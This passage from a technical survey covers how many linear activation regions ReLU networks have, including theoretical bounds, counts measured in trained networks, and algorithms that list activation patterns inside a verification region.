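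This is also the one case in which depth lowers the maximum. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons in the whole network, a single layer can realize every pattern, but a deep network with equally wide layers cannot. With one neuron in each of two layers, for example, the second neuron has only one possible state when the first is off and outputs zero, which leaves three of the four patterns. The loss is modest in larger networks. Two layers of 11 neurons have a bound of 2,449,868, which is 58% of 2^22. Serra and colleagues also show that the maximum still grows at least as fast as 2^(2N/3), where N is the number of neurons, if the number of inputs is at least a third of the number of neurons in a layer.

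The argument carries over to a verification region, where only unstable neurons can cut the region. If layer l has uₗ unstable neurons, it cuts each existing piece into at most C(uₗ, 0) + … + C(uₗ, d) pieces, so for every network R is at most the product of these sums over the layers. With five inputs and ten unstable neurons in each of six layers, the product is 638^6, or about 6.7 × 10^16. The 2^n bound is 2^60, or about 1.2 × 10^18, which is only about 17 times larger.

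### Why many crossings need steep or finely placed neurons

None of these maximum counts describes an ordinary network. Hanin and Rolnick explain why using a network with one input. Let g(x) be a neuron's weighted sum without its bias, and let b be the threshold at which the neuron turns on, so the neuron switches wherever g(x) = b. The number of activation regions in an interval is at most one plus the total number of switches there across all neurons.

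A single neuron switches wherever g crosses the height b. Suppose that b is random, with a probability density of at most C_bias. If g rises or falls by a small amount Δ over a short stretch, the chance that it crosses b there is at most C_bias × Δ. Adding up all the stretches, the average number of crossings is at most C_bias times the total distance that g travels up and down. If the average size of g's slope is at most C_grad, there are on average at most C_grad × C_bias crossings per unit of input length. The average number of regions in an interval therefore grows at most in proportion to its length and to the number of neurons, and depth affects this bound only through C_grad and C_bias.

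The folding network escapes this limit because its slopes are very large. The input to fold k runs between 0 and 1 a total of 2^(k−1) times, with a slope of magnitude 2^(k−1). At the twentieth fold, the slope is therefore 524,288 in magnitude, and the input crosses any threshold between 0 and 1 that many times.

Smaller slopes are possible if the thresholds are precise. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant, so we can divide a layer's weighted sums and biases by such a constant and correct for it in the next layer without changing any pattern. If we do this until all slopes are 1, the sum in the twentieth fold varies only between 0 and about 0.000002, and the threshold has to lie within that range. Hanin and Rolnick argue that neither large slopes nor such precise thresholds are likely at a proper random initialization, and that gradient-based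 training seems to have difficulty learning them.

*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that a folding network stops gaining folds with depth when its tents are not steep enough. If every tent has height a ≤ 1/2 instead of 1, its output never exceeds 1/2, so the next layer's inputs never pass its fold. The composition is then the first tent, scaled down. For a < 1/2, every fold neuron after the first is always off, and R drops from 2^L to 2.

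Between those heights the decline is gradual. After L folds of height a, every piece has slope (2a)^L and the output stays between 0 and a, so no piece can be wider than a/(2a)^L. With a = 0.95 and 20 folds, at least 396,000 of the original 1,048,576 pieces remain. Other changes may remove more pieces. Hanin and Rolnick's earlier paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), argues that networks close to the exponential maximum are numerically unstable, in that a small random perturbation of all the weights and biases removes most of the regions. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) also starts from the observation that the behaviour of repeated triangle waves depends sensitively on their slope.

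### The average over random networks

The theorem of Hanin and Rolnick extends the crossing argument to any number of inputs. It covers feed-forward ReLU networks with d inputs, one output, N neurons and random weights and biases, in which no two connections share a weight. That last requirement excludes convolutional networks, for which they expect a similar result but have not checked the details. There are four conditions:

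1. The weights have a joint probability density.
2. Any set of biases has a joint density, given all the weights and the remaining biases.
3. For some constant C_grad, every neuron, every input x and every m ≥ 1, the average of ‖∇g(x)‖^m is at most C_grad^m. Here ∇g(x) is the gradient of the neuron's weighted sum with respect to the input, and ‖∇g(x)‖ is its length.
4. For some constant C_bias and any k neurons, the joint density of their biases, given all the other weights and biases, never exceeds C_bias^k.

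Then there are constants δ₀ and T, which depend on C_grad and C_bias, such that for every cube with side δ > δ₀,

(average number of activation regions that meet the cube) / (volume of the cube) ≤ (T N)^d / d!  if N ≥ d,

and the right-hand side is 2^N if N ≤ d.

The proof counts corners. The part of an activation region that lies in the cube is a bounded convex polytope, so it has at least one corner. Each corner is a point where k neuron boundaries meet a k-dimensional face of the cube, for some k from 0 to d, and at most 2^k regions touch it. Conditions 3 and 4 limit how much boundary there is on average: the set of inputs where exactly k boundaries meet has an average size of at most τ^k × C(N, k) per unit volume, for some constant τ. This in turn limits the average number of corners. Summing over the faces of the cube gives

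average number of regions ≤ 2^d × [the sum over k from 0 to d of C(d, k) × C(N, k) × (τδ)^k],

and for δ > 1/τ this simplifies to the form in the theorem.

The number of layers does not appear in the bound. Hanin and Rolnick also give a reason to expect deep and shallow networks to have about the same average count. With the usual scaling of random weights, the gradient of a neuron's weighted sum has the same covariance matrix in every layer. If the network is wide enough for the neurons in a layer to be nearly independent, a neuron adds about as many regions in the last layer as in the first. The average total over the whole input space should therefore be the one-layer value, which is close to N^d/d! when neurons far outnumber inputs.

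For 300 neurons and five inputs, the estimate 300^5/120 is about 2.03 × 10^10, and the exact one-layer sum is 19,918,128,986. At that count, roughly one in 10^80 of the 2 × 10^90 conceivable patterns would occur anywhere in the input space. The folding construction for six layers of 50 neurons has about 10^22 times as many regions as the estimate. A verifier solving a thousand linear programs per second could check 20 billion patterns in about 230 days, and a verification region would contain only some of them.

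The theorem does not prove this estimate, because it bounds the density of regions in a cube, not the total. Hanin and Rolnick present the total as a heuristic that agrees with their counts in small networks. The theorem's bound is also much looser than the estimate. Following the constants through the proof gives T = 16τ, and with five inputs the factor of 16 alone multiplies the bound by about a million.

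### What the theorem gives a verifier

The theorem bounds an average over random networks, but a verifier examines one particular network. Since a count cannot be negative, at most one random network in a hundred can have at least a hundred times the average number of regions. This helps if the network is a typical draw from the distribution, but not if someone chose or designed it. Hanin and Rolnick suspect that depth affects how much the count varies between networks rather than its average. For a single layer, the total is the same for almost every choice of weights and biases, while for deeper networks it varies.

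The four conditions allow strongly correlated weights, so the theorem formally applies to trained networks too, but its constants may be much larger than at initialization. At initialization, C_grad in a fully connected network has an upper bound that depends only on the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths, which is 0.12 for six layers of 50. Hanin and Rolnick state that there is no a priori reason for C_grad and C_bias to stay bounded during training. C_bias could grow even if the gradients remain moderate. If training moves the biases to values that the weights almost determine, their density given the weights becomes very high, and many crossings require this kind of coordination. The evidence that this does not happen is experimental.

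The theorem also requires a cube with side longer than δ₀, but verification regions are small. The corner-counting bound above holds for a cube of any size, but as δ shrinks to zero it approaches 2^d, while the true count approaches 1. This happens because the proof counts a region once for each of its corners, and a region that contains the whole cube has all 2^d corners of the cube. In this limit, the bound is too large by a factor of 32 with five inputs and 2^784 with 784 inputs, so it is too loose to show that a tiny box around an image lies in a single region.

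How small a cube the theorem covers depends on the biases. In their experiments, Hanin and Rolnick drew the biases from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.001, whose density peaks at about 399. Such a large C_bias should allow small cubes, but the bound on the density of regions also contains one factor of C_bias per input. Hanin and Rolnick also show that multiplying all the biases by a positive constant c scales the whole arrangement of regions by c around the origin without changing the total number of regions. If we halve the biases, a box centred at the origin contains as many regions as a box twice as wide did before. The total therefore does not determine R for a verification region, even approximately.

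The theorem gives only 2^N for small image classifiers, such as MNIST networks with fewer than 784 neurons. MNIST is a standard set of 28 by 28 images of handwritten digits. The result is little better for somewhat larger networks. With 784 inputs, N^d/d! exceeds 2^N until the network has about 2,400 neurons, even if T is 1. The exact one-layer sum never exceeds 2^N, but it is still half of 2^N at 1,569 neurons. The average-case theory therefore gives a useful figure for networks like the five-input collision-avoidance ones, but almost none for small image classifiers.

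### Boundaries near a given input

Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, remove some of these obstacles by keeping the weights of one given network fixed and adding random noise only to its biases. They take a small ball around an input x, measure the average area of the surface inside it at which the network's gradient jumps, and divide by the ball's volume. The limit as the ball shrinks is the density of boundaries at x. Averaging this density over the data gives what they call the local complexity, which is approximately

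the sum over all neurons of the average of ‖∇g(x)‖ × ρ(g(x)),

where ρ is the density of the neuron's noisy threshold. The average includes only inputs at which a chain of on neurons connects the neuron to the output, since otherwise its switching has no effect there. A neuron contributes a lot if it is steep near the data and if its weighted sum is often close to its threshold. These are the same two quantities as in the crossing argument, but here we can estimate them for an actual trained network by sampling inputs.

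The result gives the amount of boundary, not the number of regions. With one input the two are equivalent, because a density of 3 switches per unit length means 0.6 switches on average in an interval of length 0.2, and so 1.6 regions. With many inputs, the same amount of boundary can produce very different numbers of regions. Ten parallel planes cut a ten-dimensional cube into 11 pieces, while ten planes of the same total area that each halve the cube along a different coordinate cut it into 1,024.

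The measure does provide evidence about gradients during training. When Patel and Montúfar trained a four-layer network with 200 neurons per layer on 1,000 MNIST images, the local complexity and the average gradient of the output near the data both fell late in training. They also show that the size of the weights limits the local complexity, which suggests that penalizing large weights would reduce it. Both results concern typical data points, and the boundaries may be denser around the particular input that a verifier handles.

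Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, bound the count around one data point without any randomness. Their algorithm bounds, layer by layer, how far each pre-activation can move when the input stays within a distance r of the point. If C neurons might change sign, the ball meets at most 2^C regions. C is the unstable count n under one bounding method, so 2^C is the 2^n that a verifier starts from. They tested the algorithm on images of the digits 0 and 4, reduced to 6 by 6 pixels, with r = 0.4. During training, the number of images whose surrounding ball provably lay in a single region almost always increased.

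### Networks trained to keep exponentially many pieces

Since random initialization and ordinary training seem to avoid the exponential regime, Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, force networks into it. They use the fact that a tent's peak doesn't have to be in the middle, which Telgarsky's *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) covers as well. A tent that rises from 0 to 1 at x = a and falls back to 0 at x = 1 is

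(1/a) ReLU(x) − (1/(a − a²)) ReLU(x − a),

and for a = 1/2 this is the tent map above. Every fold doubles the number of pieces, wherever its peak is.

Their networks have one input and four neurons in each layer. Two neurons compute the tent, one adds up the tents of all the layers so far, and one carries the bias. The bias needs its own neuron because the tents become exponentially smaller from layer to layer, and their thresholds have to shrink with them. In the first phase of training, gradient descent adjusts the positions of the peaks, which determine the weights. Any peak positions between 0 and 1 produce 2^L pieces after L layers, so this phase cannot reduce the number of pieces.

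Milkert and colleagues tested five-layer networks on convex functions of one variable and got errors several orders of magnitude lower than those of same-size networks with standard random weights. Their extension to several inputs, which combines copies of the one-dimensional construction, is preliminary. The exponential count therefore appears in trained networks, but so far mainly in very narrow ones designed to produce it.

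Even in these networks, the number of patterns in a small verification region depends on where the region lies. If all five peaks are at 0.1, the widest of the 32 pieces covers 59% of the interval and the narrowest is 0.00001 wide. A box inside the widest piece contains one pattern. After the first phase, Milkert and colleagues train the weights directly, and there is no longer a guarantee that the network keeps all 2^L pieces.

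## Counts measured in trained networks

The average-case theorem gives no firm guarantee for a trained network, so only experiments can show whether trained networks come near the exponential maximum. Complete counts are feasible only for very small networks or networks with two or three inputs. For larger networks, researchers count the regions along a line or in a plane through the input space, or record the patterns that sample inputs produce.

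### Lines and planes through small networks

Hanin and Rolnick provided the baseline counts in 2019. Their program adds neurons one at a time, from the first layer to the last, and keeps a list of the current regions. Each new neuron's pre-activation is affine on each region, so the neuron splits a region exactly when its pre-activation is positive at one corner and negative at another.

In "Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns", Hanin and Rolnick trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons on MNIST and replaced a varying share of the labels with random ones. A network can fit random labels only by memorizing them, so training on them should favor networks with more regions. They counted regions along lines through the all-zero input and a randomly chosen MNIST image, averaging over 100 lines and 40 training runs. Their theory predicts about one region per neuron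 along a line, or 96, and the counts stayed close to that throughout training. Networks that memorized more random labels had slightly more regions. The largest possible number along a line for this architecture is 33^3 = 35,937.

To count regions on a plane, Hanin and Rolnick trained two-input networks of the same size on random points with random binary labels for 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The networks started with about the predicted 96^2/2 = 4,608 regions. Memorizing more points raised the count by only a small factor, whereas the folding construction would give about 35 million regions with the same number of neurons. The count stopped rising at the largest set of points, which the networks essentially failed to learn.

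This changed little with the learning rate or the starting weights. With 5,000 random points, no learning rate produced more than a small multiple of the initial count. Larger starting weights left the initial count about the same, but networks that started with them had more regions when they reached a given accuracy.

Hanin and Rolnick trained several architectures on MNIST and counted regions in the infinite plane through the origin and two training images in the 784-dimensional input space. The counts began near half the square of the number of neurons, or 1,800 for a network with three layers of 20 neurons. They fell slightly early in training, recovered, and never grew exponentially.

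### How the task and the training method change the count

More recent counts also suggest that there is no exponential growth, but they show larger changes than the baseline, mostly decreases. Qi and colleagues trained the same three layers of 32 neurons on random points with random labels. They listed every region inside the square from −1 to 1 by moving from each region to its neighbours until no new ones appeared. These are their averages over five runs.

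| Training points | Regions at the start | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs | After 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,219 | 1,784 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 1,511 | 2,730 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 1,288 | 2,233 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,457 | 1,360 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 289 | 97 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 | 44 | 41 |

With 500 points the count rose to 3.7 times its starting value, which is still a small constant factor. With 10,000 points it fell to one twenty-eighth of its starting value. A network of this shape has fewer than 2,300 weights and biases, so it probably cannot memorize 10,000 random labels. Qi and colleagues found that it formed no effective boundary between the classes, which matches the failure Hanin and Rolnick saw on their hardest task.

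The size of the collapse depends on the optimizer. With 5,000 points, the count after 10,000 epochs was 452 with Adam, the optimizer in the main experiment, and 962 with plain stochastic gradient descent. Qi and colleagues classify both as collapsed, but 962 is only about 16% below the starting count.

The changes were smaller with three inputs, though Qi and colleagues trained for only 100 epochs. The network with 32-neuron layers started with about 12,657 regions in the cube from −1 to 1. Training reduced this to 12,209 with 10,000 random points and to 6,163 with 100,000.

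A verifier usually examines a network trained on a learnable task rather than on random labels. Qi and colleagues also tested how many pieces training can use when the target is learnable. They trained three-layer networks on functions of one variable with a known number of straight pieces, and accepted a fit if the error never exceeded 0.02. Their bound for lines implies that a function with 16 pieces requires at least five neurons, but the smallest network that succeeded had 144. No network succeeded for 24 or 32 pieces, although the largest had 192 neurons. Training can apparently fail to produce enough useful pieces even when the target needs far fewer than the theoretical maximum.

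The training objective also affects the number of regions. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, compared networks trained with labels and networks trained by self-supervision, which learns from unlabelled images by comparing altered copies of them. They used the same architecture for every method on a given dataset and counted the regions on a plane through three images from different classes. The table gives these counts, with accuracy in brackets. Fashion-MNIST is a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST.

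| Training method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, with labels | 12,817 (88.0%) | 78,178 (80.1%) |
| SimCLR: pulls copies of one image together and pushes different images apart | 4,297 (83.5%) | 8,080 (75.7%) |
| MoCo: the same idea with a stored queue of other images | 8,731 (66.4%) | 35,996 (70.9%) |
| SimSiam: only pulls copies together | 3,653 (79.2%) | 10,731 (75.2%) |

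The ordinary classifier had about three times as many regions as SimCLR on MNIST and nearly ten times as many on Fashion-MNIST. Muthivhi and van Zyl suggest that pulling copies together makes them share activation patterns, so regions merge, and that pushing images apart has the opposite effect. The claim about pushing images apart fits the MoCo results better than the SimCLR results. The classifier was also more accurate in each of these comparisons, so part of the difference may reflect how much each network had learned. Still, networks of the same size differed by nearly a factor of ten, so the number of neurons alone predicts a slice count only roughly.

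Training can also be designed to raise the count. Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, added a penalty on large pre-activations that is strongest early in training and then fades. A small pre-activation at a training point usually means the neuron's boundary passes nearby. They trained networks with two inputs on 500 random points and counted every region in the square from −1 to 1. The penalty increased the count in both a plain network with five layers of 32 neurons and one with residual connections (links that skip over layers). With the penalty, both networks also had higher test accuracy for most of training.

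### Counts over the whole input space

Exact pattern counts for trained networks go back to 2017, when Serra and colleagues wrote a network as a mixed-integer program in which every realized pattern corresponds to a solution, and had a solver list the solutions. They applied this to networks with a few dozen neurons trained on MNIST. Serra and Ramalingam (released in 2018, published in 2020) replaced the full list with a probabilistic lower bound. They added random constraints to the program, each removing a large share of the patterns, and inferred the total from how many constraints it takes to eliminate every solution. This was considerably faster than exact counting and gave values of a similar order of magnitude. They also used the trained weights to tighten the upper bound, which helps most when layers are narrow.

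The best current evidence on the total number of regions in deep networks with a few inputs comes from Gaines and Bi (2026), *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*. They trained small networks to separate three clusters of points, then listed every region in the whole input space. For each known region, their algorithm solves one linear program per neuron to find which neurons' boundaries form the region's sides, then crosses each side to reach a neighbouring region. They repeated this for five datasets per architecture.

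Hanin and Rolnick's heuristic is that depth leaves the average total unchanged. The exact formula for one layer makes it easy to check this against the counts for layers of 16 neurons.

| Inputs | Layers of 16 | Counted regions, mean ± standard deviation | One layer with the same number of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 42,243 ± 8,608 | 41,449 |
| 4 | 3 | 223,000 ± 72,000 | 213,053 |
| 4 | 4 | 624,000 ± 96,000 | 679,121 |
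| 5 | 2 | 269,000 ± 49,000 | 242,825 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.78 million ± 0.19 million | 1,925,357 |
| 5 | 4 | 5.03 million ± 1.07 million | 8,303,633 |

In trained networks with up to four layers, five of the six average counts lie within one standard deviation of the one-layer value. The exception, with five inputs and four layers, is about 40% lower. The heuristic concerned random networks, so this agreement after training is a stronger result than it predicted. The spread of 11% to 32% also fits the suspicion that depth changes how much the count varies.

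The agreement breaks down when the layers are as narrow as the input. With four inputs and four layers of four neurons, Gaines and Bi counted 448 regions on average, while a single layer of 16 neurons has 2,517. Layers this narrow lose many of the independent directions that Serra and colleagues' upper bound tracks.

These networks have at most 64 neurons, and separating three clusters is an easy task. Gaines and Bi could not finish the count for a network with 128 neurons and eight inputs that predicts house prices in California. They stopped after 8 million regions, while the one-layer formula gives about 1.5 trillion.

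### What slices and samples leave out

Every region that a line or plane passes through is a region of the network, so a slice count is a lower bound on the total, though it can be an extremely weak one. However many inputs a single layer has, a plane passes through at most as many of its regions as the layer could have with two inputs. The 64-neuron Hadamard layer with t = 0 realizes all 2^64 patterns in its box, but a plane through that box meets at most 2,081 of them. The count grows in high dimensions because of crossings of three or more boundaries, and a typical plane misses all of these crossings.

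The MNIST slices in the baseline study therefore show that the network does not fold its input many times along typical directions, but not that it has few regions in 784 dimensions. Half the square of the number of neurons is the number of regions that one layer would give in a plane.

A rough calculation with Hanin and Rolnick's initialization shows that the gap can appear along a line even inside a small box. They drew the first-layer weights with variance 2/784 and the biases with standard deviation 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an MNIST image has a length of about 9, and a first-layer neuron's weighted sum at the image typically has a magnitude of about 0.5. On the line from the all-zero input to the image, this sum grows in proportion to the distance, so it reaches 0.001, the standard deviation of the biases, after about 0.2% of the way. Nearly all the first layer's switches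 on that line are therefore close to the all-zero input.

Inside the box of half-width 0.1 around the image, the line changes the weighted sums by about a tenth, so it probably crosses no first-layer boundary. But other inputs in the box can change every pixel in the direction that most raises or lowers a given neuron's sum, which moves that sum by about 3 either way. All 32 first-layer neurons are therefore truly unstable, and the box contains at least 33 patterns. The line count, though correct, gives no useful information about the box. These results apply before training, which may move the boundaries.

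Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, recorded the activation patterns that the training data produced in four trained networks. Three had four layers of 40 neurons, and the fourth, for Boston house prices, had two layers of 20.

| Dataset | Inputs | Training rows, about | Patterns that the rows produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating curve | 1 | 1,600 | 64 |
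| Two concentric circles | 2 | 1,600 | 530 |
| Boston house prices | 13 | 405 | 155 |
| Credit applications | 35 | 7,900 | 7,423 |

Every pattern counted in the last column occurs, so the counts are lower bounds. For one input the bound is informative, because a single layer of 160 neurons would have 161 patterns on the whole line. For the credit data, almost every row had its own pattern, so the count mainly reflects the number of rows, and a larger dataset would very likely have produced more patterns. The one-layer formula gives more than 10^35 patterns for 160 neurons and 35 inputs.

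Random sampling can also miss small activation regions in a verification box. If a region takes up a millionth of the box's volume, 10,000 random inputs have about a 1% chance of hitting it. A verifier cannot ignore such a region, because a counterexample may lie in it.

Counts over a whole space or a large square include regions that a small box never touches, so they are too high for a verification region, which is usually far smaller. Qi and colleagues' network started with about 1,151 regions in the square from −1 to 1, roughly a quarter of the 4,608 that Hanin and Rolnick's estimate gives for the whole plane. With three inputs, the cube from −1 to 1 held about 12,657 regions, while the one-layer formula gives 147,537 for the whole space.

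### Regions near the data

Verification boxes sit around data points, so the density there matters more than the average. Within the region of the earlier layers that contains a given point, a neuron's pre-activation z is affine with some gradient a. The neuron's boundary is then at distance |z|/‖a‖ from the point, provided that the nearest point of the boundary lies in that region. Wei and colleagues use this formula to justify their penalty.

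They also prove that if I neurons have boundaries inside a small neighbourhood of a data point, the neighbourhood contains at least I + 1 regions. This extends the one-layer minimum to neurons in any layer, but their conditions amount to requiring that each boundary is one flat piece inside the neighbourhood. The path argument used earlier for one layer gives the same minimum for bent boundaries too, if no two neurons share a stretch of boundary.

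The evidence is mixed on whether data points lie where region boundaries are dense or sparse, but two studies suggest that boundaries become sparser around them. Patel and Montúfar found that the density of boundaries near MNIST images fell late in training, and Zhu and colleagues found a growing number of images whose surrounding ball lay in a single region.

Gaines and Bi sampled 10,000 training points for each of three networks and found that regions containing training data tend to have more neighbours than the average region. For two image classifiers, regions with data were also more often unbounded, meaning they extend infinitely far in some direction. For the house-price network, which predicts a number, they were less often unbounded than the rest. Gaines and Bi suggest that a classifier may concentrate its boundaries between the classes and leave the data in the outer regions, while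 a regression network must bend around the data.

If that is right, a box around a typical image would contain fewer patterns than a box of the same size between two classes, but the measurements only weakly support this. For the image classifiers, Gaines and Bi analysed the last few layers, whose inputs are 5 or 10 numbers computed by earlier layers, and a small box in pixel space does not correspond to a box in the space of those inputs. Large regions are also more likely to contain a data point, so regions with data could differ from the average region even if boundaries were equally dense everywhere.

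In the networks Sudjianto and colleagues studied, training points were spread unevenly across regions. In the network for the two circles, the most populated region held 62 of about 1,600 training points, while many regions held only one. Of the regions with data, 85% in this network and 98% in the credit network contained points from only one class, counting regions with a single point.

Robust training, which teaches a network to keep its answer when the input changes slightly, should reduce the number of patterns in a box if it moves boundaries away from the data. None of these studies tested this by counting regions for a robustly trained network and an ordinary one side by side. The closest result is from *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, which adds a training penalty for unstable neurons, those whose computed bounds over the box have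 opposite signs. The penalty is almost the reverse of region seeding, and it lowers the number of unstable neurons n and therefore the limit of 2^n on R. R itself may not fall, because some of the neurons that become stable may have been falsely unstable before, and stabilizing those leaves R unchanged.

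## Listing every pattern in a verification region

For some networks, a program can list every pattern realized in X and so find R exactly, which is not possible with slices or samples. With this list, one can also check any property of the form f > 0 by solving one linear program per pattern.

Two families of algorithms list every activation pattern in a verification region X. One pushes X through the network layer by layer and cuts it into pieces. The other starts in a single activation region and crosses its faces into the neighbouring regions.

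### Cutting up the region layer by layer

Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, keep a list of pieces of X. With each piece they store a matrix M and a vector c such that the values in the current layer equal Mx + c for every x in the piece. The list starts with X itself, the identity matrix and a zero vector. The program then does the following in each layer:

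1. For every piece, multiply M and c by the layer's weight matrix and add the biases to c. Row i of Mx + c is now the pre-activation of neuron i on that piece.
2. Take the neurons one at a time. On each piece, find out whether the neuron's pre-activation takes both signs.
3. If it is never negative, leave the piece unchanged. If it is never positive, replace row i of M and entry i of c with zeros.
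4. If it takes both signs, cut the piece in two along the neuron's boundary. The part where the neuron is on keeps its row, and the part where it is off gets zeros.

In the two-neuron square, p runs from −7 to 3, so the program cuts the square along p = 0. On the piece where P is on, q is at least 2, so the program leaves that piece whole. On the piece where P is off, q runs from −3 to 6, so the program cuts again along q = 0. This gives three pieces, one for each realized pattern.

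Each cut splits one piece into two that both contain actual inputs, so the list never shrinks. It grows from one piece to R in exactly R − 1 cuts and never holds more than R. For each unstable neuron, finding the smallest and largest pre-activation on a piece takes two linear programs. Neurons that the verifier's bounds already show to be stable need none. With n unstable neurons, the total is therefore at most 2nR linear programs. For 50 unstable neurons and 1,000 realized patterns, that is at most 100,000 programs, compared with about 10^15 possible on/off combinations of the 50 neurons.

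A falsely unstable neuron requires solving up to two programs per piece but never splits a piece, so loose bounds slow the listing without adding patterns to it.

Implementations differ mainly in how they test whether a neuron takes both signs on a piece. The star-set method in the verification tool NNV solves an optimization problem for each test, as in the count above. Yang and colleagues instead store the corners of each piece and check the neuron's sign at every corner, as Hanin and Rolnick's counting program does.

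To cut a piece, the program then has to find the corners of the two parts. It stores a *face lattice*, which records all the faces of the polytope (corners, edges, sides and so on) and which faces contain which others. The boundary crosses every edge that has a positive corner at one end and a negative corner at the other, and each crossing is a new corner. The boundary also crosses any larger face that contains a crossed edge, and this crossing is a new face with one dimension fewer. The new faces contain one another in the same way as the faces they came from, so the program can copy these relations from the old lattice.

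This is fast with few inputs. A box with five inputs has 32 corners and 243 faces, counting the box itself. A box with 784 inputs has about 10^236 corners, so no computer can store its face lattice. Optimization-based methods don't have this problem because they can describe the same box with 1,568 inequalities.

### Walking from region to region

The other family needs only one input in X to start:

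1. Evaluate the network at that input to get its activation pattern.
2. Write the activation region as a set of linear inequalities, one per neuron plus the sides of the box.
3. For each neuron, check whether its inequality forms a face of the region. A linear program can do this by leaving the inequality out and testing whether the others alone allow a violation of it.
4. For each face, change the state of the neuron behind it to get the neighbour's pattern, and add that pattern to a queue if it is new.
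5. Take the next pattern from the queue and go back to step 2. Stop when the queue is empty.

The walk finds every pattern because X is convex and a path between any two regions can cross the boundaries one at a time, as in a single layer.

In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), Xu, Vaughan and colleagues first remove the neurons whose boundaries do not cut the box, since changing their state would lead out of it. Their program then walks between the regions of the first layer, and inside each one it walks between the smaller regions that the second layer creates, and so on through the remaining layers. Their example network, with two inputs and one layer of 20 neurons, has 91 regions in the square from −1 to 1. Only eight of these lie in the small box they examine, and only four neurons form faces of the starting region.

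Step 4 can go wrong if boundaries coincide. Suppose a first-layer neuron has pre-activation x and a second-layer neuron has pre-activation ReLU(x). Both are off for negative x and on for positive x, so changing only the first neuron's state would give a pattern that no input produces. To handle this, Vincent and Schwager (2022) prove in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* that a neuron can change state at a face only if its inequality is a multiple of the one that defines the face, or if its pre-activation is constant on the region. They also reduce the work in step 3 with a quick bounding-box test that removes up to 90% of the unnecessary inequalities before any linear program is solved.

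A walk can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, whereas a layer-by-layer method has no complete region until it reaches the last layer. Vincent and Schwager compared the two on four of the collision-avoidance networks using Property 3, which requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. On the two networks that violate the property, the walk found a violation in 0.01 seconds each, while the face-lattice method took 6.66 and 5.45 seconds. On the two that satisfy it, the walk had to visit every region and took about twice as long as the face-lattice method (19.7 seconds against 9.4, and 31.9 against 17.3).

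*Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) describes GeoCert, a 2019 algorithm by Jordan and colleagues that visits regions in order of their distance from an input a. It computes the distance to each newly found face with a convex program and always crosses the nearest face next. In every region, it also computes the distance to the closest point where the classifier's label changes. Once the next face is at least as far away as the closest such point found so far, that point is the nearest one anywhere, so GeoCert can stop without listing any region farther out.

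Lim and colleagues' algorithm, LayerCert, explores the layers in a nested way, as Xu and colleagues do. Lim and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, LayerCert solves fewer and smaller convex programs than GeoCert. It can also discard a first-layer region and everything inside it if a quick bound shows that the label cannot change there.

### How many neighbours a region has

Step 3 tests every unstable neuron, but few of them may form a face. For a single layer with d inputs, regions have at most 2d neighbours on average, even inside a box. When a new hyperplane passes through m existing regions, it splits each one in two, adding m regions and m faces. It also cuts some of the old faces in two. Each of these cuts is a face between two of the m patches on the new hyperplane, which has d − 1 dimensions, so the same rule in one dimension fewer gives at most (d − 1)m of them. Each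 hyperplane therefore adds at most d faces for every region it adds, so R regions have at most dR faces in total. Each face belongs to two regions, so the average is at most 2d.

Gaines and Bi state the same limit for fully connected networks of any width and depth, over the whole input space and for all but exceptional weights. In their trained networks, the average stayed below the limit and approached it as the networks grew. With four inputs and layers of 16 neurons, it rose from 7.32 for one layer to 7.85 for four, compared with a limit of 8. With five inputs, it rose from 9.02 to 9.80, compared with a limit of 10.

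For deep networks, however, the theorem appears to need an extra condition. The argument treats each neuron's boundary as an input space with one dimension fewer, and applies the rule there, but a bent boundary can close up on itself. With three inputs, it can form a closed surface with g holes (a doughnut has one). Suppose that earlier neurons cut this surface into F polygons and that four edges meet at every corner. Euler's formula then gives 2F + 4g − 4 edges. A wide layer can contain many neurons with nearly equal weights and slightly different biases, so that their boundaries are nested. A region between two neighbouring boundaries has one face on each of them and one for each side of its polygon, so these regions average 6 + 8(g − 1)/F faces. With two or more holes, this is above 2d = 6. The excess is small when F is large, and nothing in the measured networks suggests that it matters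 in practice, so 2d remains a reasonable working figure.

When there are few inputs, most of the walk's tests in step 3 therefore fail. With five inputs and 50 unstable neurons, an average region has at most about 10 neighbours, so at least 40 of its 50 tests find no face. The walk still has to run them all, because the limit doesn't show which neurons form the faces. It therefore solves up to nR linear programs, a bound of the same kind as for the layer-by-layer method. The limit does keep the bookkeeping small, because the walk reaches each region only about 2d times on average.

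With 784 inputs, the limit of 1,568 helps only when there are more than 1,568 unstable neurons, because a region never has more neighbours than there are unstable neurons. The 64-neuron Hadamard layer shows how much the number of neighbours can vary. At t = 0, every region around the centre of the box has 64 neighbours. At t = 32, the region with every neuron off has 64 neighbours and each of the other 64 regions has one, so the average is just under 2.

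### Exact counts for the collision-avoidance networks

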